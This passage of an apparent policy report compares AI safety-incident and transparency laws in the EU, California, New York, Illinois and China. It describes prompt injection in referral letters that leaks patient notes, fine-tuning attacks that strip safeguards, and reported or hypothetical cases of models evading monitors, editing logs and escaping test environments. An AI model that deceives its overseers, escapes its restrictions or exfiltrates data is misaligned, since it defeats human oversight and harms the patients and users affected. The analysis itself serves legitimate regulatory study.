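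| Safeguard test results | Can negotiate for them | Has only what is public | Contract or standard |
| Notice before the model changes | Can negotiate for it | Controls its own copy | Contract |

Both companies have to test their apps with realistic hospital documents, including some that contain hidden instructions. The API company should repeat its tests when the developer changes the model, and find out how the developer stores patients' data. The open-weights company has more work, although its model won't change without warning. It has to check that its model file is genuine, keep the software that runs the model patched, and replace any filters that run only on the developer's servers.

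Suppose attackers hide instructions in referral letters, and the API company's app sends patients' notes to an outside address. The company confirms the attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

1. It sends the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, both through ENISA's platform.
2. It tells affected hospitals about the flaw and how to limit the damage, for example by turning off the import of outside letters. The hospitals must separately consider their duties under data protection law.
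3. If the flaw is in the model, it tells the developer. It also has to fix or contain the problem in its own app.
4. It files a final report on the vulnerability within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

If the company asks the developer for details on Monday morning, the transparency chapter allows the developer two weeks to reply, and both of the company's urgent deadlines will have passed by then. A contract requiring a response within 24 hours would solve this if the company negotiated it before the attack.

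The developer and the company may also disagree about whose flaw it is. CMS thinks such vulnerabilities typically come from how a company integrates the model, not from the model itself. Here, the developer could reasonably reply that the app should never have been able to send notes to an unknown address.

The developer can change the model on its own servers and protect all its API customers at once. But if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover its service, it has no duty under that Act to warn its other customers. They would have to rely on their contracts or on the developer's willingness to follow the UK code. The AI Act requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date, but sets no deadline for warning customers about an attack.

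The open-weights company has the same reporting deadlines if the same attack hits it. It must also notify whoever maintains the model and, if it has written a fix, share the relevant code or documentation. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that support open-source software for commercial use ("stewards" in the Act) must report too, to the extent that they are involved in development. But the maintainer may have no list of everyone who downloaded the weights, so some companies could keep using the vulnerable version for years.

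### Customers who weaken the safeguards

Documentation describes the model as the developer released it, but customers often change the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that in doing so, a customer may degrade a model's safeguards without noticing.

Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training, both in open models and in models available through an API. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary medical notes could therefore end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

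Deliberate changes to a model can be hard to detect. Halawi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4 on examples that together taught it to give encoded answers to harmful requests. Each example looked harmless, so a developer that screened them separately would have seen nothing wrong.

Both experiments used older models, so they don't show how often today's models lose their safeguards. Williams and colleagues also found verified cases of real-world harm "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. The experiments are still a good reason to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning.

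To check whether its changes have weakened a model's safeguards, a customer needs the developer's original tests and their results. Suppose the developer shares 500 prohibited requests, of which the released model refused 490. If the customer's version refuses only 425, it answers 75 of them instead of 10, and the customer knows that its changes weakened the safeguards. If the customer knew only that the developer had "tested the model for safety", it would have nothing to compare its own results with. Annex XII does not require the developer to share the requests or the results.

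The AI Act rarely makes customers responsible for documenting the models they modify. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues (2023) in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The $200 attack on Llama 2 showed that removing safeguards can be cheaper still, so the compute threshold is a poor guide to this risk.

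Regulating every customer would be difficult because there are so many: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and rules requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for example by limiting some kinds of fine-tuning. They would add duties for customers only where customers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A developer can enforce limits on fine-tuning when customers use the model through an API, but not once it has published the weights.

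### Could the documents help attackers?

A detailed security document could also help an attacker. A list of the requests that got past a filter is close to instructions for doing so, and a description of the filter makes it easier to design new attacks. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep some test results private, although they can also use that reason to hide poor testing.

The usual reply is tiered disclosure, in which each reader gets only the detail it needs. The EU form already works this way for other information. For example, customers learn the range a model's parameter count falls in, while the AI Office can ask for a more precise figure. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers can mark how sensitive a report is, and in exceptional cases a country's cybersecurity team can delay sharing it with other countries' teams.

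A developer could publish the types of attack it tested against a model's safeguards and a summary of the results. It would also give customers the failure rates for each type and advice on protecting their products. Only authorities and vetted testers would get the exact wording of successful attacks until the developer had fixed the weakness. The maker of a hospital app doesn't need that wording to learn that hidden instructions in long documents often work, and that it should restrict what the app can do after reading such a document.

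Tiered access works less well when almost anyone can become a customer. A document that 18,000 organisations can read is unlikely to stay secret, so the most sensitive details should go only to a smaller, vetted group. That would exclude many small companies that need the tests to check their own fine-tuned models. If the developer has access to those models, it could run the tests for the companies and return only the scores.

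Deciding what to disclose is harder for open-weight models, because the developer can't tell customers from attackers among the people who download them. Secrecy about weaknesses is also less useful, because attackers can run unlimited tests on their own copies. Developers can therefore more easily justify publishing general warnings and defensive advice for these models, although EU law often requires no customer documentation for them because of its open-source exemption.

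## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, while Congress has not. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and both use most of California's definitions. All three laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Developers must also report a narrow class of incidents to the state.

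### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes the bill as a stricter version of the later law.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The two thresholds were close, since at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 56 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations would cost $112 million. Critics objected that the bill had no way to add other measures to the threshold as the technology changed. It might eventually have covered routine models while missing smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training.

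*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, based its principles on "trust but verify". A Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind this approach. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The state therefore trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies check the claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

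The legislature credited the working group in SB 53's findings, and Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. The law provides for little verification. It doesn't require outside testing, and it gives no state agency the power to test a model or inspect a developer's records.

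### Which developers and models SB 53 covers

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition includes computing power the developer "intends to use", so a company can fall under the law before it finishes training. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A big company therefore can't avoid the stricter duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

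Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but sells only $50 million of services a year is not a large frontier developer, whatever its model can do. It must still publish basic facts about the model, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblower protections, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so if the start-up fails to report an incident, it breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

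The main duties also apply to each model separately. A large frontier developer doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it is the company's best. This gap already affects some of Anthropic's leading models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require them to.

Only a handful of models exceed the threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If efficiency keeps improving, many of those 200 could be less capable than models below the threshold.

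SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would have to amend the law for any recommendation to take effect.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

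Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
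- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The wording on cyberattacks is narrower than in the 2023 federal order, which covered models that enable powerful attacks by anyone. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack, the developer could argue that a human was overseeing the model.

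The "single incident" condition also excludes losses that reach the threshold only when unrelated incidents are added together. A hundred unrelated thefts of $20 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The definition excludes risks from information already available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is similar to the idea of "marginal risk" in NIST's draft guidance. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

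### The safety framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, according to the text of the law reproduced by AGORA. The developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outsiders to assess both, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively itself. The framework must also cover security for unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, internal governance, risks from internal use, relevant standards, and when the developer will revise the framework.

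The law lets the company decide each of these for itself. A developer could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model reaches it and still meet the requirement to describe its approach. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also choose their own criteria, but they must justify them to a regulator that receives the full text. California receives only the published version, which may omit trade secrets and security details. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 has no procedure for the state to request it.

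Making the framework binding gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Suppose a company promises that two outside teams will each spend 20 days testing every new model. Anyone with access to the records can check whether this happened, and a breach could cost the company up to $1 million. A promise to use outside evaluators "where appropriate" is much harder to break, so the company's lawyers will probably prefer it.

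The law requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes it harder to back out of a commitment, but a developer could still weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments described earlier. A "system card", the document that leading companies already publish with new models, is enough if it contains this information.

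The reports are public, so downstream customers can read them too. Customers may learn more about a model's dangers from them than from the EU's customer documentation, but the law does not require the reports to list known attacks or to give the details that make a test result meaningful, such as the testers' skill, time and access.

A separate rule bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. This rule may do more to improve the quality of the evidence. For example, if a developer reported "no significant uplift" from a study with 20 people in each group, California's attorney general could ask whether it was reasonable to present that result as reassuring.

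### Reports on internal use

Developers often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before they sell it, for example to write code for the next one. The transparency report comes too late to cover that period because it is due only when the developer releases the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving the model to outside testers for evaluation doesn't count as a release.

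California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to summarise for the Office of Emergency Services "any assessment" they make of the catastrophic risks of using their own models. These risks include a model getting around oversight mechanisms. Developers must send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. Only state employees with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through records requests.

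This is clearer than EU law, where lawyers still dispute how far the AI Act applies inside a developer's own company. However, the state receives only a summary of the assessment, and the word "any" implies that there may be no assessment to summarise. The interim wording of the 2023 federal order had the same weakness. California's framework requirement partly compensates, because a company must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and carry out any regular assessments it promises.

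Three months is also a long time in AI development. A company that sends its summary on March 31 and starts using a more capable model on April 1 could wait until the end of June to tell the state about the new model's risks.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois use essentially the same list:

| Incident | Does someone have to be killed or injured? |
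|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of model weights that "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, property damage above $1 billion is enough |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring | No |

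Developers would not have to report most thefts of model weights under the three states' laws. For example, if thieves copied a model and used it to steal $200 million from banks, the developer would have no incident to report, because nobody was hurt and the loss was well below $1 billion. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have to report the theft within five days, however the thieves used the model.

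Deception is the only item on the list that can qualify without causing harm. It qualifies only if it occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

For example, a company's coding agent might switch off a monitoring program and edit the logs to hide what it did. If engineers set up the situation to see whether the agent would do this, the company doesn't have to report the result. If it happened during ordinary work, the company has to judge whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. The exemption also doesn't cover an agent that deceives its developer during a mathematics test, because nobody designed the test to bring out deception.

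This item doesn't cover a model that breaks out of its restrictions without deceiving anyone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

### Deadlines, and what happens after a report

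A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already meets the definition of a critical safety incident, which leaves an odd gap. If a developer loses control of a model that is interfering with a chemical plant, the rule doesn't literally apply until someone is injured, unless the model has also deceived its developer or already done catastrophic damage. A sensible company would call the authorities anyway, and other laws may require it.

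The state's reporting form requires only the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises the state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. The criticism fits the wording of SB 53, whose five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of published documents but doesn't mention the logs an investigator would need. Signatories to the EU's Code, by contrast, send regular updates and a final report, and keep the records for at least five years.

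Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It may pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

### Using a federal rule instead

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting requirements, so that developers don't have to report the same incident twice. The federal document must have reporting standards at least "substantially equivalent" to the state's and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

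A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the office. It then complies with California's incident rules by meeting the federal standard, and violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Suppose the office designated a voluntary federal guide with a 72-hour reporting deadline. A company that opted in and reported on the fifth day would face a state penalty, although no federal official could punish it and California's own deadline would still be ten days away.

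The federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California, so the state could receive fewer reports than it does now. The substitution covers only the section on incident reporting, so the company would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and send its summaries on internal use. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states have such provisions. Developers can choose whether to use them, whereas federal preemption would displace the state rules.

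### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Several violations could lead to a larger total fine in California, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. The reputational damage from a lawsuit would probably cost a company more than the fine.

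The state has no power to inspect companies, so it depends heavily on employees to learn what a company has left out. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors and officers every quarter.

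The protected group is small. For example, an engineer who works on advertising and sees a report that incident staff have suppressed has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### SB 53 in its first year

Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish, but not the reports developers send to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised summary of incidents by January 1, 2027. The summary may reveal little, because so few companies are above the threshold that even a short description could identify the developer, and because the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

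Reports may be few compared with the number of worrying events. In November 2026, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Few such escapes would meet SB 53's definition if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.

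In a Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer and colleagues name three difficult questions California still has to settle: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. By the time of publication, one of the writers worked at the state's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

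Identifying which developers the law covers is difficult, partly because California has no register of frontier developers. Training compute is usually confidential, and a private company may not publish its revenue. If a company decides that its model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations and files nothing, the state has no routine way to notice.

More detailed frameworks would be easier to enforce, but could also lock developers into today's methods while the models change. Incident reports are hard to sort because the same office may receive a developer's account of a model deceiving its monitors and a complaint from someone offended by a chatbot. The office has to find the serious cases quickly, and a developer's initial report may be only a paragraph long.

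Singer and colleagues also think California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models. The state began to address this in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. A report for Newsom in November recommended going further, with compulsory outside testing and wider incident reporting.

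### How the other two states compare

New York and Illinois keep California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its system of published frameworks. The table lists the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
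| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

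Lawyers disagree about whether the three states' laws amount to one system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The laws are closer to a single standard for published documents, since a developer can probably use one framework for all three states. They are closer to a patchwork for incident reports, which go to different offices on different schedules.

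Developers will often start writing an incident report to meet the shortest deadline. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, it must report the incident to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The California report is not due until March 16, but the developer will already have written most of it.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting developers choose their own test methods. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the results unchecked, the point on which Illinois differs from California and New York.

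### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted the RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced its text in 2026 with wording much closer to California's. The final version left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, but kept the 72-hour deadline, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, starts the 72-hour reporting period when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't delay its report by keeping an investigation open. The rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

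New York requires a little more in the framework. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" the ten subjects, while California asks how they "approach" them. They must also send summaries on internal use to the state every three months, and they need the state's agreement to use a different schedule, which developers in California can choose themselves.

New York's biggest addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the programme's costs. The statement lists the developer's offices in the state, its major owners and three contact people. A missing or false statement can cost $1,000 a day. The state publishes a list of registered companies. Accredited universities in New York are exempt for academic research.

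Unlike California, New York requires a company that reports under a federal standard to send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

New York's law lets the responsible office write regulations and includes suggested subjects for them, including information after a critical safety incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office. The state could therefore use regulations, rather than a new law, to require the follow-up investigations that LaRoche finds missing.

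The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It has opened registration, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law in court.

### Illinois's SB 315

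Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. Large developers must register from January 2027, but have until January 2028 to publish frameworks and begin yearly audits. Incident reports go to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency, and a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

The audit is the main difference from California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets out how it works:

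1. The developer hires a third party with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
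3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. If the framework promises ten days of red-teaming before each release, the auditor can confirm that the testers worked for ten days, but the bill doesn't require the auditor to judge whether that was enough to find the model's dangerous abilities.

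The audit covers the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries on internal use. The rules on incident reporting are in a different section of the bill, which the auditor doesn't have to check. The auditor would still have to look at incidents indirectly, because the framework describes how the developer identifies and responds to them.

The auditor sees documents that the state doesn't. If a company redacts a test result from its transparency report, the auditor can compare the redacted and unredacted versions and assess whether the public one is misleading. Officials can request the audit report but not an unredacted copy, so they depend on the auditor to describe any problem clearly.

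Under the independence rules, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor every year, so an auditor who wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient. The bill requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest, but it neither has the state choose the auditor nor limits how long an auditor can serve.

The bill also requires developers to supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then compare many models automatically, if companies report similar tests.

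Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal whistleblower channel for employees, with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists the channel among Illinois's improvements on California. New York's Act has no whistleblower rules.

Illinois lets a developer comply with its whole Act by meeting a federal standard instead, which is a broader substitution than California allows. But the federal standard must require outside audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal rule that only set deadlines for incident reports might therefore replace California's reporting duty but leave every Illinois duty in place.

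## Duties in China and South Korea, and Britain's proposed principles

China gives some companies as little as an hour to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But its reporting rules cover illegal content, illegal use and damage to computer networks, so they generally do not require a developer to report a dangerous ability it discovers while testing an unreleased model. South Korea has had a law covering the most capable models since January 2026, and Britain proposed four international principles in November.

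### China's rules for public AI services

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI安全指数*, an edition of its safety index for AI companies, reviewers commended Chinese developers for several practices that domestic law requires, including incident reporting. How much credit the reporting deserves depends on which incidents the law covers.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example by retraining the model) and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers someone using the service for illegal activity, it must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end their access. It must also keep records and report the activity.

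The rule on illegal activity covers some of the misuse that worries governments elsewhere. A developer that catches a customer using its model to prepare a cyberattack must report it even if the attack never happens. California's SB 53 would not normally require a report until someone was hurt or damage exceeded $1 billion.

The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. A developer that runs a chatbot or sells access through an API is a provider, but merely testing a model or publishing its weights doesn't make a developer one. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Chinese legal and industry experts, including one from the developer DeepSeek, wrote in a 2025 *Science* article that Chinese regulation exempts research and the open-sourcing of models. They acknowledged that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with frontier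 models. Leading Chinese developers often publish their weights, so the exemption matters a great deal there.

### The security assessment and filing

Providers must also complete a security assessment and a filing through the local cyberspace authorities before they launch a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that 48 new services and 46 applications or functions completed the filing and registration procedures in January and February 2026. The authorities may take down a service that skips the filing, especially if it has many users or generates illegal content, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

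A national standard in force since November 2025 supports the filing, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, and sets some unusually precise limits:

- A provider may not use a data source if more than 5% of a random sample contains illegal or unhealthy information.
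- At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- The provider must regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted.

The 90% requirement is stricter than it first appears because it applies to the model's raw answers, before any filtering. A developer can't get a badly behaved model through the test by adding a good filter. But a model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still pass. All failures also count equally, so one working recipe for a nerve agent would lower the pass rate by 0.1 percentage points, the same as one insulting joke.

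Testing under the standard gives good evidence of how often a chatbot produces prohibited content, but much less evidence of how far the model could help a skilled attacker. Assessing that would take human uplift studies or realistic hacking tests. The standard's translators thought it unclear how enforceable its stricter measures were, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

### The four-hour deadline for network incidents

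The other reporting duty comes from general cybersecurity rules that took effect on November 1, 2025. They set out how companies must comply with existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information but add no new substantive obligations, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

China's incident reporting rules cover every network operator in the country, including foreign companies. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that an operator must report an incident once it reaches the "relatively large" level, for example by affecting the personal information of more than a million citizens. Operators have four hours to report, or one hour if they run critical information infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting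 Measures* (2025) notes that the four hours probably start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, though the rules don't specify this.

Under China's rules, an AI company that discovers a hacker has copied the records of two million Chinese users must report the breach within four hours. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report a serious breach involving its model. Four hours leaves little time to investigate, so an early report is more useful for raising the alarm than for explaining what went wrong.

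According to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), an incident must actually harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and the harm must negatively affect the nation, society or the economy. Stolen model weights are arguably data, but the threshold of a million people's records doesn't help a developer judge how serious the theft of a single weights file is.

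The table applies both sets of rules to a Chinese developer that runs a public chatbot:

| Event | Does the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot produces illegal content | Yes, under Article 14 |
| A user plans a cyberattack with it | Yes, under Article 14 |
| A hacker copies two million users' records | Yes, within four hours |
| A thief copies the model's weights | Only if the harm is serious enough |
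| A test shows that an unreleased model could help make a pathogen | No |
| A model escapes its test environment but harms nothing | No |

In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, came closer to covering AI incidents specifically. Its guidelines on AI emergency response divide incidents into content, data security and cyberattacks, set four levels of severity, and call for companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. One example of a content incident is an AI system sharing hacking techniques. But AI Safety in China points out that the guidelines don't mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

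### What China added in 2026

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes its new clause on AI, under which the state will strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The clause gives developers no new duties.

According to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*, new rules on AI companions require a provider to have a security assessment when it launches such a service, makes major technical changes, or passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The rules are mainly about emotional dependence, so they are unlikely to produce evidence about weapons or hacking.

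Chinese officials have started paying more attention to those dangers. On September 14, the standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that AI is beginning to improve itself, with the speed and direction of progress potentially exceeding human control. The framework contains guidelines for developing models and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

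China may add more specific tests and rules. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark to evaluate models. In November, China was preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, partly for fear that AI could escape human control. AiSeek, in *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, found no timetable. Standards that cover development could fill the largest gap in the current rules if they require developers to share what they find in testing.

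In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Nothing in the 2023 measures required Z.ai to give the government its test results before publishing them.

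### DeepSeek's own rules

For now, the clearest Chinese rules on dangerous abilities come from a developer. On December 3, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These closely resemble the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code must assess. DeepSeek tests every model it intends to open-source without the safeguards that run on its own servers. In each risk area, it then compares the model with those of other companies, as Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains:

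| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek needs to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below frontier models with controlled access | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | Evidence of an adequate safety margin, and the committee's approval |

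The comparison judges marginal risk, but a model's tier depends on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes the weights of a stronger model, a DeepSeek model in L2 can drop to L1 without becoming any safer. If several developers used this method, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Since the policy isn't law, DeepSeek can also change it.

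### South Korea's AI Basic Act

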